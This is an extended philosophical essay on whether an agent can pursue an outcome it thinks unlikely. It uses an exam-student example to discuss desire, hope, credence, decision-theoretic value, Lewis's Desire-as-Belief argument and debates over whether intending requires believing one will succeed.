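# Whether goals can target outcomes that the agent expects to be unlikely

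## What the question asks: goals, wishes and expectations

People often work towards outcomes that they do not think will happen. For example, a student may prepare for an exam she expects to fail, or a traveller may run for a train he believes he has missed. Such cases raise the question of whether an agent can have a goal that it considers unlikely to be achieved, and whether a description of the agent should then record its goals and predictions separately. Philosophers have discussed this mostly as a question about desire and intention. Logicians, decision theorists, psychologists and neuroscientists have encountered it while building or testing accounts of how agents choose.

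Suppose the student knows that she has a 0.20 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.05 chance if she does not. She values a pass at 100, a fail at 0, and studying itself at −10. She studies, even though she expects to fail either way, since the chance of failure is 0.80 with study and 0.95 without it.

### Wanting, aiming and trying

A desire is an attitude in favour of a state of affairs, and it need not lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but does nothing to get one, because there are none in the house and she does not feel like going out. According to the most widely held theory of desire, her craving is a desire because she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her a mango, and would do it if it were less trouble. Read strictly, this theory would not cover the exam student,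 who does not believe that studying is likely to produce a pass. A comparative reading fits her better. She is disposed to do what she believes will make a pass more likely, and studying raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.20.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent organises its choices to bring about. A student may want sunshine on the day of her exam, but it is not one of her goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes one way to identify a person's goal. It reports the view that people explain an action by citing its purpose, and that what the person would have done in other circumstances settles which purpose it was. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it if it had been tasteless, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health.

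The same test applies to the student. If she would stop studying on learning that it made no difference to her result, then passing is her goal, whether her chance of passing is 0.20 or 0.90. If she would keep studying anyway, because she likes the subject or has promised her father, then she has a different goal, possibly one she fully expects to achieve. Anyone who doubts that people pursue unlikely outcomes can try to redescribe every apparent case in this second way, so the example needs to stipulate that she studies in order to pass.

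An intention is a commitment to do something, and it guides further planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, philosophers broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which someone who grudgingly does her duty wants to do it. Michael Bratman argued that even a person's strongest desire can lack the commitment of an intention. Once the student has decided to study on Saturday, she stops reconsidering, turns down an invitation and looks for her notes. She clearly intends to study, but philosophers dispute whether she also intends to pass, because some hold that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it.

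The dispute also affects how to define "try". Ludwig (2021), in *Let me go and try*, analyses trying to do a thing as doing something with the intention of doing that thing, and interprets "doing something" broadly enough to include a paralysed person who tries to move and does not. Bratman allows for a weaker case, in which a desire for the outcome guides what a person does although the person does not, strictly speaking, intend the outcome. A neutral definition is that trying to bring about an outcome means doing something for the purpose of bringing it about. By that definition, the student is trying to pass.

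The central notion for belief is credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The student's credence that she will pass if she studies is 0.20. Much of the philosophical literature instead uses the notion of settled belief, which a person either has or lacks. The traveller "believes he has missed the train" in this sense, but he may still give a small credence, say 0.02, to the train's running late, and that may fully explain why he runs.

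### Three meanings of "expect"

In the sense that matters most for the student, expecting an outcome means giving it a credence above one half. But her teacher may privately share her pessimistic forecast and still sensibly tell her "I expect you to pass", because the teacher is making a demand. Basu's *The Ethics of Expectations* points out that a lecturer can sensibly say she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will, whereas nobody can sensibly say that they expect rain tomorrow but do not believe it will rain. Basu also describes an aspirational use, common among parents and teachers, in which expecting something of a person means placing hope in who that person may become.

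People easily shift between predicting and demanding. *Expressing Expectations* (Crespo, Karawani and Veltman 2018) mentions drivers who expect the car to start when they turn the key, which is a prediction, and who then kick the car when it does not, as though it had broken a rule. The paper's formal model uses the same mathematical ordering of possible situations for both attitudes. The ordering represents a prediction or a norm depending on whether it is interpreted as ranking situations by how normal or how good they are.

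In the remaining, technical meaning, the expected value of an action or a gamble is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It need not be a value that anyone predicts. *“Expected” value*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, gives the example of four numbered objects dropped at random into four numbered spots. Over many repetitions, the number of objects in their right places averages 1. On any single try, though, the most likely number is 0, with a probability of 0.375, compared with 0.333 for exactly one match. The expected number of heads in three flips of a fair coin is 1.5, which no set of three flips can produce. Similarly, a decision theorist can compute an expected value for studying, but the student will either pass or fail.

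The grammar of "expected" makes all this harder to see. It looks like an ordinary adjective, so an expected outcome seems to be a kind of outcome, as a red car is a kind of car. Brons (2026), in *On the Semantics and Metaphysics of “Expected”*, argues that the word usually works like "believed" instead, and reports somebody's expectation about a thing. This matters for any claim that agents aim at expected outcomes. If "expected" means demanded, the claim is close to trivial, at least for demands that agents make of themselves. If it refers to averages, the claim loosely states a rule for weighing risks. The student is a counterexample only if "expected" means thought likely.

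### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually describe the difference between belief and desire with the metaphor of "direction of fit". The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) quotes it. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If they differ from the detective's record, the record is wrong and the detective should correct it. A belief is like the record in that it should change if it does not match the world, whereas a desire is like the shopping list in that a mismatch gives the person a reason to change the world.

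Before an exam, a student expects to fail but wants to pass. Her expectation should respond to evidence: if she came across an easier past paper, she ought to become more confident that she will pass. Her desire doesn't have to change in response to such evidence. If she fails, her desire will be unsatisfied, but that won't mean she was wrong to have it.

Anscombe also noticed that the words alone do not reveal the attitude behind them. "I am going to fail this exam" can be a forecast, from someone who has not prepared enough. It can also announce an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, imagine a person who means to fail in order to impress a love interest. They separate the two by the speaker's grounds, which are evidence in the case of the forecast and the attractions of failing in the case of the intention. (They go on to argue that both attitudes are beliefs,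 so accepting the distinction does not commit anyone to treating intention and belief as different kinds of state.)

The literal meaning of the metaphor is still unsettled. Michael Smith proposed a psychological reading, on which a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to survive and to dispose the person to act. Sobel and Copp object that an experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The driver would lose that belief only by *believing* the appearance, and if the account requires this, it uses belief to define belief. They also give an example about desire. Sue, a fair-weather fan of the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, stops wanting them to win as soon as they start losing. Her attitude is a real desire while it lasts, even though it does not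 survive contrary facts.

These objections count against using direction of fit to *define* belief and desire. The exam case requires only that the two attitudes are held to different standards, which Sobel and Copp accept. Like Sue, a student could come to care less about passing as her chances fell. Desires can change with expectations in this way, but the example gives no reason to think that they must.

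### Possibility, rationality and modelling

"Can goals target outcomes that the agent expects to be unlikely?" contains three questions, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones.

1. Can an agent have such a goal?
2. Can such a goal be rational?
3. Should a model of an agent store its goals separately from its predictions?

Whether an agent can have such a goal depends on what goals are. If aiming at an outcome involves predicting that it will happen, then the student is not aiming to pass. Perhaps she is aiming only to improve her chances, which she can confidently expect to do.

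Whether someone can have a goal is a separate question from whether the goal is rational, because people have many goals they would be better off without. If the burden of studying rose from 10 to 90, the student could still have passing as her goal, but few people would advise her to study. So an example showing that people can pursue an unlikely outcome may do nothing to justify pursuing it.

The question about models concerns the equations or programs researchers use to represent an agent. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes the traditional position, named after the philosopher David Hume, that explaining why someone adopts a means to an end takes both a belief and a desire, and that desires do not reduce to beliefs. The paper quotes David Lewis's summary, "Any values can go with any credences". Decision theory keeps probabilities and values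 separate in this way, and so does reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The main challenge comes from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between a model's predictions and what is observed. Some versions of active inference describe goals as a kind of prediction.

Suppose a model of the student has a single entry for passing. If the entry is her forecast, it is 0.20 when she studies, and we can't tell from that number that she is working to pass rather than to fail, which is far more probable. If the entry is instead set close to 1 to represent her aim, the model no longer contains her forecast. A modeller might find a cleverer encoding that reproduces her behaviour without a second store. One can therefore consistently hold that her goal is possible and rational while doubting that the best model of her needs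 separate goals.

### Unlikely, impossible and out of one's hands

"She has no chance" can describe at least three situations, and arguments about one often do not apply to the others. The numbers are the student's credences that she will pass.

| Version of the exam | If she studies | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passing is unlikely | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| She believes passing is impossible | 0 | 0 |
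| Passing is beyond her influence | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first row is the original case. Crespo and colleagues call an outcome an unlikely possibility if it occurs in at least one situation that a person has not ruled out, but in none of those that best fit the person's expectations. People mostly ignore such outcomes when making decisions, unless the stakes are high, which is why homeowners insure against fire.

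For the second row, suppose the student learns that she missed a compulsory laboratory session and that the college will record a fail whatever mark she gets. She now passes in none of the situations she considers open. Donald Davidson held that nobody can intend to do what they believe to be impossible, and Marušić and Schwenkler explain why impossibility differs from difficulty. A person can respond to evidence that something will be hard by working harder or planning better, but cannot respond in this way to evidence that it is impossible. The student's own view is what matters here. If the college has confused her with someone else, she could still pass, but that does not help her to aim at a pass until she finds out.

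In the third version she sat the exam last week and her script is with the examiner. She gives herself a 0.20 chance, and nothing she reads tonight will change it. Studying now would be just as useless if she had done well and put her chance at 0.90, so low probability is not essential to this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire has parallels for both altered cases. A person may want pi to be a rational number, which is impossible, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Defenders of the theory that desires are dispositions to act can reply that these attitudes are wishes rather than desires, or that a disposition to act is present even here, though sensible people seldom act on it. If a desire need not lead to action, these attitudes can be called desires. They are still poor candidates for goals, because the student has no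 choice left to organise around the result.

The original student does have such a choice, because her two numbers differ, unlike those in the altered versions. An argument that it is pointless to pursue what one cannot affect therefore does not apply to her, however low her chances are.

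## Wanting what one does not expect

The exam student wants to pass but gives herself only a 0.20 chance. If David Lewis was right that any values can go with any credences, that combination is not irrational.

1. A rational agent has credences in the various ways the world might be, and she also values some of those ways more than others.
2. The rules for rational credences tell her to obey the laws of probability and to respond to evidence. They do not mention her values.
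3. No further rule requires someone with particular credences to have particular values.
4. So an agent can coherently value passing above failing, whatever her credence that she will pass.

Most of the controversy concerns the third step. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) describes opponents of Hume who think that a rational person who believes something to be good must have a corresponding desire. The conclusion holds even if they are right, because their rule connects the student's desire to pass with how good she thinks passing would be, and she can be certain that a pass would be good while doubting that she will get one. To reject the conclusion, a critic would need a rule connecting how much she values a pass with how likely she thinks it is.

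Desires still depend on beliefs in other ways. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, mention someone who wants a hammer partly because he believes it will let him hang a picture. Beliefs also affect the appeal of a broad outcome such as passing, since there are better and worse ways to pass. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out the version of decision theory that Lewis used, took the value of a proposition A to be an average over the ways in which it could be true:

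V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Here V stands for value, P stands for credence, and exactly one of the possibilities Sᵢ is true. Each possibility is weighted by its probability given A. Suppose the student values a distinction at 160 and an ordinary pass at 85, and gives them credences of 0.04 and 0.16. If she passes, she has a one-in-five chance of a distinction, so a pass is worth 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 85 = 100. She then learns that the examiner is strict and halves both credences. A pass is still worth 100, because its value depends on the chance of a distinction given a pass, which is unchanged, and does not depend on her overall credence in passing.

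### Wishing, choosing and wanting

Jeffrey's formula gives no value when the credence in A is 0, because probabilities conditional on A are then undefined. Yet people seem to want things they regard as impossible. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle addressed such cases by distinguishing wishing from choosing. He wrote that it makes sense to wish for immortality, but that anyone who claimed to choose something impossible would seem silly. A person can also wish for a particular athlete to win even if he can't affect the result, whereas people choose only what they think they could bring about themselves. Aristotle added that wishes relate more to ends and choices to the means. For example, we wish to be healthy and choose what will make us healthy.

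In Aristotle's terms, the student wishes to pass and chooses to study. He limits choice to what is in a person's power but sets no minimum probability, so she can wish for an unlikely outcome and choose the steps towards it. If failure is already certain, she can still wish to pass, but she can't choose steps towards passing.

English marks some of these differences with separate verbs. A student *wants* to pass while the result is open. Later she *wishes* she had passed, if she knows she failed, or is *glad* that she passed. The linguist Irene Heim gave an influential account of these verbs in her 1992 paper *Presupposition Projection and the Semantics of Attitude Verbs*. Roughly, "she wants to pass" is true if, starting from any situation compatible with her beliefs, she prefers the most similar situations in which she passes to the most similar ones in which she does not. This comparison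 requires that her beliefs leave both results open. "Wish" involves a similar comparison, but the person believes that the outcome is false, so the comparison has to include situations she has ruled out. Heim's comparison takes no account of how likely the situations are, so a student with a 0.01 chance of passing can want to pass in the same sense as one with a 0.99 chance.

Heim also discussed counterexamples in which people want something they are certain will happen or certain will not. A man who hires a babysitter because he wants to go to the cinema tonight may have no doubt that he will go. Heim proposed considering only what the man believes will be the case *however he decides to act*, which leaves open both going and staying at home. Someone can also say "I want this weekend to last forever" while knowing that it will end in a few hours. Heim suggested that such a speaker has a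 mildly split personality, in which a reasonable part accepts that time passes and a passionate part has lost sight of it.

The remedy for the cinema case is well motivated, since a person deciding what to do has to treat the options as open. The idea of a split personality is less convincing, because the speaker need not be confused. It seems simpler to say that speakers normally use "want" to signal that an outcome is open, but sometimes use it more loosely. When the student loses her last chance and switches from "I want to pass" to "I wish I could pass", her beliefs have changed, but her preference may be the same.

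### Hope against the odds

Under the orthodox definition in philosophy, to hope for an outcome is to desire it and to believe that it is neither impossible nor certain. The person's credence in the outcome must therefore be strictly between 0 and 1. The student's credence of 0.20 meets this condition, and so would a credence of 0.001.

Adrienne Martin argued in *How We Hope* (2014) that this definition leaves something out. Stonestreet recounts her main example in a review of the book. Alan and Bess have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Both join a trial of an experimental drug that they know has a 1% chance of helping, and they want a cure equally strongly. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says the slim chance of a cure motivates her. Both hope, but Bess "hopes against hope". Fredericks (2016), reviewing the book in *Mind*, describes a similar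 contrast between a person who says "It is unlikely, but possible" and one who says "It is possible, but unlikely".

In Martin's explanation, Bess takes two further steps. She regards the 1% chance as enough to license acting on her desire, and she then treats the desire as a reason to make plans, imagine being cured or feel optimistic. Her credence still has to fit the evidence, so she would be irrational to raise it to 10% because she wants to live. Whether to license hopeful activities is a practical question that depends on whether they serve her other ends. Stonestreet imagines Bess explaining that staying optimistic is the only way she will hold herself together. On this account, two people can respond differently to the same odds without either misjudging them.

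Treating a desire as a reason in this way resembles adopting a goal but can fall short of it. Bess might treat her desire as a reason only to daydream, which does nothing to bring about a cure. A gloomy student, by contrast, might feel no optimism and still study because it improves her chances.

Martin's account also has critics. Stonestreet points out that Alan might say "I can't help hoping", which is puzzling if hope depends on what a person judges to be a good reason. Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, argue that instrumental rationality does not govern an important class of hopes, which they call fundamental. A follower of Hume could reply more simply that Bess has a desire that Alan lacks, to keep her spirits up. On any of these views, Bess can hope for a cure while her credence stays at 1%.

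### Whether desire grows as probability falls

People can hope intensely for unlikely things, which may suggest that desire strengthens as probability falls. Jeffrey's theory can seem to imply exactly this. It measures the desirability of a proposition by how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true, compared with the status quo, meaning her prospects as she now sees them. It is no news to the student that she will either pass or fail, so Jeffrey gave such tautologies a desirability of 0. His averaging formula then requires that

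V(pass) × P(pass) + V(fail) × P(fail) = 0

As before, a pass is worth 100 and a fail 0, ignoring the effort of studying. If the student's credence in passing is 0.20, their current prospects are worth 20, so news of a pass would add 80. If it is 0.95, their prospects are worth 95, and the same news would add only 5.

| Credence in passing | Value of present prospects | News of a pass | News of a fail | Gap between pass and fail |
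|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | +95 | −5 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 20 | +80 | −20 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 95 | +5 | −95 | 100 |

As the credence approaches 1, the news value of a pass approaches 0. Jeffrey concluded that someone who believes a proposition to be true "cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), compare this with Socrates' claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have. Their example is a person who is almost certain to survive the day. She would not be excited to learn that she will survive, but would presumably be devastated to learn that she will not. The strength of the second reaction suggests that survival matters to her as much as ever.

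News value depends on the agent's starting point, so it is a poor measure of how much a pass matters to her. Her stake is the difference in value between passing and failing, which is 100 in every row of the table. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes two ways to measure desirability when credences change. One can hold fixed the values of fully detailed possibilities, or keep tautologies at 0, which moves the zero of the scale whenever credences change. Schwarz compares arguing over which is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

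The benefits of studying also show why news value is the wrong measure of what is at stake. A better-prepared student might have a 0.80 chance of passing without further work and a 0.95 chance with it. Studying raises her expected value by 15 before costs, as it does for the original student, even though after studying, news of a pass would be worth only 5 to her and 80 to the original student. The news value measures the most that each student should then give up, on the same scale, to make passing certain.

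Long odds may make some people care more about an outcome, but that would be a psychological change that widened the gap itself. Jeffrey's arithmetic is not evidence of such a change.

### Believing that something would be good

Lewis's best-known argument about desire and belief is against Desire-as-Belief, his name for the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(Å), where V(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1, and Å (read "A-halo") is the proposition that A is good. In papers published in 1988 and 1996, Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with the standard rules for revising credences.

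The simpler argument, from 1996, assumes that learning A does not change how desirable A is, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance. If Desire-as-Belief holds both before and after the agent learns A, then her credence in Å must equal her credence in Å given A. But ordinary evidence can make those two credences differ.

Suppose the student worries that passing would commit her to a career she would hate. Her credence that passing would be good is 0.50, her credence that she will pass is 0.20, and she treats the two as independent. A reliable adviser then tells her that she will pass, or passing would be good, or both. This eliminates the case in which she fails and passing would have been bad, which had a probability of 0.40. Her credence that passing would be good rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Her credence that it would be good *given that she passes* is still 0.50,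 because the adviser eliminated none of the cases in which she passes. Desire-as-Belief and Invariance together require these numbers to be equal, so she cannot satisfy both if she revises her credences in the standard way.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. The news value of a pass shrinks to 0 as the student becomes certain of it, so learning that she will pass changes its desirability. But this reply depends on the scale used for desirability. Schwarz derives Invariance from Jeffrey's own averaging formula by holding fixed the values of fully detailed possibilities, and Lewis's argument works on that scale. Hájek and Pettit instead respond to Lewis by letting the proposition Å vary with the agent's state of mind, so that "passing would be good" may express one proposition before the adviser speaks and another afterwards. Lewis had anticipated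 this move and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make Å the claim that A is *objectively* good.

The simple equation has another problem, which does not depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and we think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. But a credence already close to 1 cannot double. Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) had proposed a more flexible thesis, that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. This thesis allows for degrees of goodness, and Broome argues that it is consistent with decision theory.

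Lewis's argument is not about the separate proposal that to desire an outcome is to believe it *will happen*. A student who is certain that a pass would be good and desires it to degree 1 satisfies Desire-as-Belief, even if her credence in passing is only 0.20. If desire were the belief that the outcome will happen, she would desire a pass to degree 0.20 and a fail to degree 0.80.

Equating desire with prediction also gives desire the wrong structure, as the comparison of utility with probability in Schwarz's lecture notes makes clear. The probabilities of incompatible outcomes add up, but a person who would be equally happy with a picnic in either of two parks is not twice as pleased to learn that it will be in one or the other. And since a tautology has probability 1, if desire were prediction, nobody could desire anything more than that it will either rain or not rain. Junker and colleagues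 report that Colin Klein has built on Lewis's view of desire to criticise theories that explain action by predictions alone. Such theories can allow for the exam student only if the predictions that stand in for her desires are not her considered forecasts.

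## Whether intending to succeed requires believing that one will

The exam student can want and hope to pass while giving herself only a 0.20 chance. Whether she can also *intend* to pass is more controversial. According to the success-belief thesis, which philosophers often call "cognitivism" about intention, anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. The thesis concerns settled belief, not credence. If it is right, a student who expects to fail does not intend to pass, however hard she studies.

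### Why intending seems to involve believing

People usually announce their intentions with statements about the future. Someone who has decided to go to a party says "I will go to the party", which has the form of a prediction and is false if she stays at home. This is why Anscombe's sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can be either a forecast or a declaration of intent. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that assertions express beliefs, so if assertions also express intentions, the simplest explanation is that intentions are beliefs. The thesis would also explain why "I will go to the store today, but I don't believe that I will" sounds absurd. Davidson objected that sincerely saying "I will" may require the belief even if intending does not. Marušić and Schwenkler reply by asking how anyone could then express the intention itself.

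Another argument starts from people's knowledge of their own actions. Anscombe held that a person who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, quotes an example from Kieran Setiya, who imagines humming Beethoven's Ninth with no idea that this is driving his wife crazy, and so not driving her crazy intentionally. Clark adds that if you are about to open a door and do not know that there is a cat behind it, you may be going to let the cat out, but you do not intend to. These examples show that intending requires some awareness of what one is going to do, but not how confident one has to be, and the student is well aware that she might pass.

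Planning gives the thesis stronger support. Suppose Petra intends to visit Paris in February. She will make plans to see friends there and reserve a place on a bicycle tour to Versailles. As Marušić and Schwenkler point out, these arrangements make sense if she believes that she will be in Paris, but are puzzling if she thinks it an open question. Even the strongest desire to go would not require her to arrange anything.

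Plans also have to be consistent. Petra can want to spend Saturday in Paris and want to spend it in New York, but it would be irrational to intend both. If the success-belief thesis is true, intending both would mean believing that she will be in two places at once, and the rule against contradictory beliefs explains what is wrong. In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer similarly explains why people ought to intend the necessary means to their ends. Suppose a man intends to travel to New York and believes that he will get there only if he buys a ticket, but does not intend to buy one. According to the thesis, he believes that he will travel. He has therefore failed to draw the obvious conclusion that he will buy a ticket, so the rules for beliefs would explain this mistake too, without a separate set of rules for intentions.

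### How the belief relates to the intention

Supporters of the thesis disagree about how the belief and the intention are connected. In *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), Paul Grice held that a person who intends to act is sure that she will. This view creates a puzzle, which Grice describes in a passage quoted in Kneer's *Success and Knowledge in action*. Someone who announces an intention makes a factual claim about what she will do, but she cannot support it with evidence in the usual way, because she is deciding what to do, not predicting it. According to Clark, Grice's solution was that she infers that she will act from the fact that she now wills the action.

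Gilbert Harman also held that intending involves believing that one will succeed. David Velleman went further and identified an intention with a belief that makes itself true, which the agent accepts in order to make it true rather than because it already is. In Setiya's early view, an intention is a belief that refers to itself and motivates like a desire. For Marušić and Schwenkler, an intention is simply a belief about what one will do, based on reasons for doing it. In their example, a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He works out the answer by considering the cost, his obligations and whether he would enjoy it, not by looking for evidence about how often he attends weddings.

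Clark accepts that intending entails believing but denies that the intention *is* the belief, just as being a planet entails orbiting a star although the star is not part of the planet. If you intend to sleep in the parlour and end up in the attic, your belief about where you would sleep was false, but it would be odd to call your intention false. Clark also uses an example of Sarah Paul's in which Anna decides to leave her lover and sincerely believes that she will, but her motivation is far too weak for her even to try, so she has the belief without the intention. This is a good reason not to identify the two, but it doesn't count against the success-belief thesis, which says only that there is no intention without the belief.

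### Doubtful copies, rescues and free throws

Davidson's best-known counterexample, from his 1978 essay *Intending*, is a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if all ten copies turn out legible, the man has certainly made them intentionally. Davidson was attacking Anscombe's claim about knowledge of one's present actions, but Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, notes that the example is easily adapted to future actions, since the man could intend to make ten copies tomorrow without believing that he will succeed.

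Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, doubts that the original case is so clear. Nobody who picks the winning number in a lottery wins intentionally, and the copier's success is uncertain too. Perhaps he is only pressing hard intentionally, which may result in ten copies. But a lottery player can do nothing to make one number more likely to win than another, whereas the copier has some control over whether he succeeds. He presses hard because this makes the bottom copy more legible, and he would change his pen if he noticed that it was too soft.

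Michael Bratman gave examples that are directly about intentions for the future. In one, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that once he is on his bicycle he may go onto "autopilot" and ride past. In another, a person commits fully to a difficult rescue while believing neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. Even if these cases refute the success-belief thesis, they do not show that the exam student can intend to pass, because the student thinks that she will probably fail, whereas Bratman's rescuer has no settled view about the outcome.

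Marušić and Schwenkler reply that in all such cases the person has a partial intention, matched by a partial belief. Sometimes she has not completely made up her mind, as when Annie intends to go to a party but might stay at home. In other cases the intention has an unstated condition. If Petra is worried about an airline strike, she intends to fly to Paris provided that there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly if there isn't one. They say that the condition in the bookshop case is that the cyclist's memory does not lapse, and that a basketball player, Isaac, intends to make a free throw on the condition that he does not shoot it wrongly.

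The strike is a convincing example because it is separate from anything Petra does. Isaac's condition is much less informative. If "shooting it wrongly" covers all the ways he might miss through his own error, then he believes little more than that he will score unless he misses. The exam student could be just as sure that she will pass if she answers enough questions correctly. Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, also notes that when the condition of a conditional intention does not hold, the person has neither carried out the intention nor failed to. If the same applies to Isaac's condition, a badly aimed shot would not count as a failure to do what he intended, even though he set out to score and did not.

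### The reply that they only intend to try

Harman's simpler answer was that people who doubt they will succeed intend only to *try*. The copier intends to try to make ten copies, and the student intends to try to pass. Each can be confident of trying. Archer concedes that in ordinary speech we often say people intend things they are unsure of achieving, but suggests that cognitivists can use the word more narrowly for theoretical purposes, just as biologists don't count spiders as insects although many people do.

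John Brunero argued that this answer preserves the success-belief thesis but deprives the cognitivist of an explanation of why an agent should take the necessary means, which was one of the main reasons for accepting the thesis. Suppose a man wants to lift a heavy log off his porch, is unsure that he can, and believes that he will lift it only if he bends his knees. If he does not intend to bend them, he seems irrational. But if he intends merely to *try* to lift the log, it is hard to see why that would be irrational, because he could still try with his legs straight and fail.

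Archer's solution is a stricter account of trying:

1. A person is trying to do something only if she does everything that she believes is necessary for doing it and correctly believes is entirely up to her.
2. The man believes that bending his knees is necessary, and it is up to him.
3. So he is not really trying to lift the log unless he bends them.
4. If he intends to try, then, he ought to intend to bend his knees.

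This is plausible in many cases. We would not accept that someone was trying to start her car if she left the key in her pocket, knowing that it had to be in the ignition. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* describes Emma, who goes to an auction with $500 and bids for a vase. She stops bidding when the price rises above $350, and at that point she has stopped trying to buy it.

Archer's requirement does not explain why the exam student should study if she is trying to pass. She has a 0.05 chance of passing without any work, so she does not believe that studying is *necessary*. The usual rule about intending necessary means does not explain this either. But much of what people do in pursuit of unlikely outcomes only improves their chances, and a complete account of trying would have to cover it.

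If the student intends only to try, she has done everything she intended once she has studied hard and sat the exam. Yet she will still regard a fail as a failure, not just a disappointment. A cognitivist can explain this by saying that trying to pass is doing something for the purpose of passing, so the attempt has its own standard of success, which a fail does not meet. This seems right, but it means that the student aims to pass without expecting to. Even if the "only trying" reply shows that we should not call this aim an intention, it doesn't show that her real goal is the attempt.

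### Replacing belief with credence

Some philosophers have weakened the thesis. David Pears argued in 1985 that intending requires only some credence in success. A person can intend to climb Mount Everest while thinking it extremely difficult, so the minimum must be very low, though it cannot be zero. Setiya later proposed that someone who intends to act is at least more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise be. Alonso also considers minimum credences of 0.5 and 0.33. The lower figure would allow for people like Bratman's rescuer, because philosophers often treat a credence between about 0.33 and 0.66 as suspending judgement.

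The differences are considerable. Suppose the rescuer gives herself a 0.40 chance of success, and the student would not study unless she intended to pass.

| What intending to succeed requires | Student (0.20) | Rescuer (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Being sure of success (Grice) | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Credence above 0.5 | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Credence above 0.33 | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
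| More confidence than she would otherwise have (Setiya) | Qualifies, since 0.20 exceeds 0.05 | Qualifies if her resolve raised her credence |
| Credence above 0 (Pears) | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The weakest versions fit the examples best, but Alonso objects that they give up what made the original thesis attractive. Suppose I intend to visit New York next weekend but have a credence of only 0.4 that I will be there, and so 0.6 that I will not. Going by these credences alone, I would be more inclined to plan on mending the garage door at home than on having dinner with a friend in New York. I might still plan the dinner, because I value it much more. If the dinner would be worth 100 and the repair 20, planning the dinner has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, and planning the repair only 0.6 × 20 = 12. But then my credence explains the plan only together with my values, which are not part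 of the belief that the intention was supposed to supply.

A defender could say that my credences and values together lead me to take the trip for granted when I plan. Alonso replies that my planning then depends on some attitude other than credence. This attitude rests partly on how much I value the dinner, whereas belief is supposed to rest on evidence alone. Someone may also plan around an intention without having made the necessary evaluations.

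A weaker requirement also makes it harder to explain why intentions should be consistent. If Petra believed that she would spend Saturday in Paris and also that she would spend it in New York, she would contradict herself, but she could coherently have a 0.40 credence in each. So if intending required only a credence of this size, the rules for credences would not explain why she should not intend both. A requirement weak enough to admit the student therefore cannot explain much about planning, though this does not show that intending without any credence in success is possible.

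### Partial intentions and the fallen tree

Richard Holton proposed that the intention itself can be partial. In his main example, a tree has fallen across a driveway. The owner plans to lever it away with a crowbar. If that fails, he will try cutting it up with a chainsaw, then dragging it away with his car, and as a last resort he will call an expensive tree removal service. He doesn't believe outright that any particular method will be the one that moves the tree, so Holton says he has a partial intention to move it by each method. An intention is partial when the person also has one or more alternative intentions for achieving the same end. Holton argues that partial intentions, like partial beliefs, can be about incompatible outcomes, as when someone thinks that it may or may not rain.

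In a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet doubts that the example requires a new kind of intention. The owner can fully intend a single plan to use the crowbar, then the chainsaw if the crowbar doesn't work, and so on. These steps do not conflict, since the owner takes each later one only if the earlier ones fail.

Holton also describes a man who plans to return his overdue library books on his way home but, knowing that he may forget, takes his laptop so that he can renew them online. Ginet interprets this as a plan to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he does not. Archer rejects a similar analysis, arguing that "if I don't return them, I will renew them" is logically equivalent to "I will return them or renew them". Returning the books would be enough to make that true, so the man would have no reason to pack the laptop. But a contingency plan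 is more than a commitment to making such a sentence true. Planning what to do if he forgets gives the man a reason to prepare for forgetting, so Ginet's interpretation can explain why he takes the laptop.

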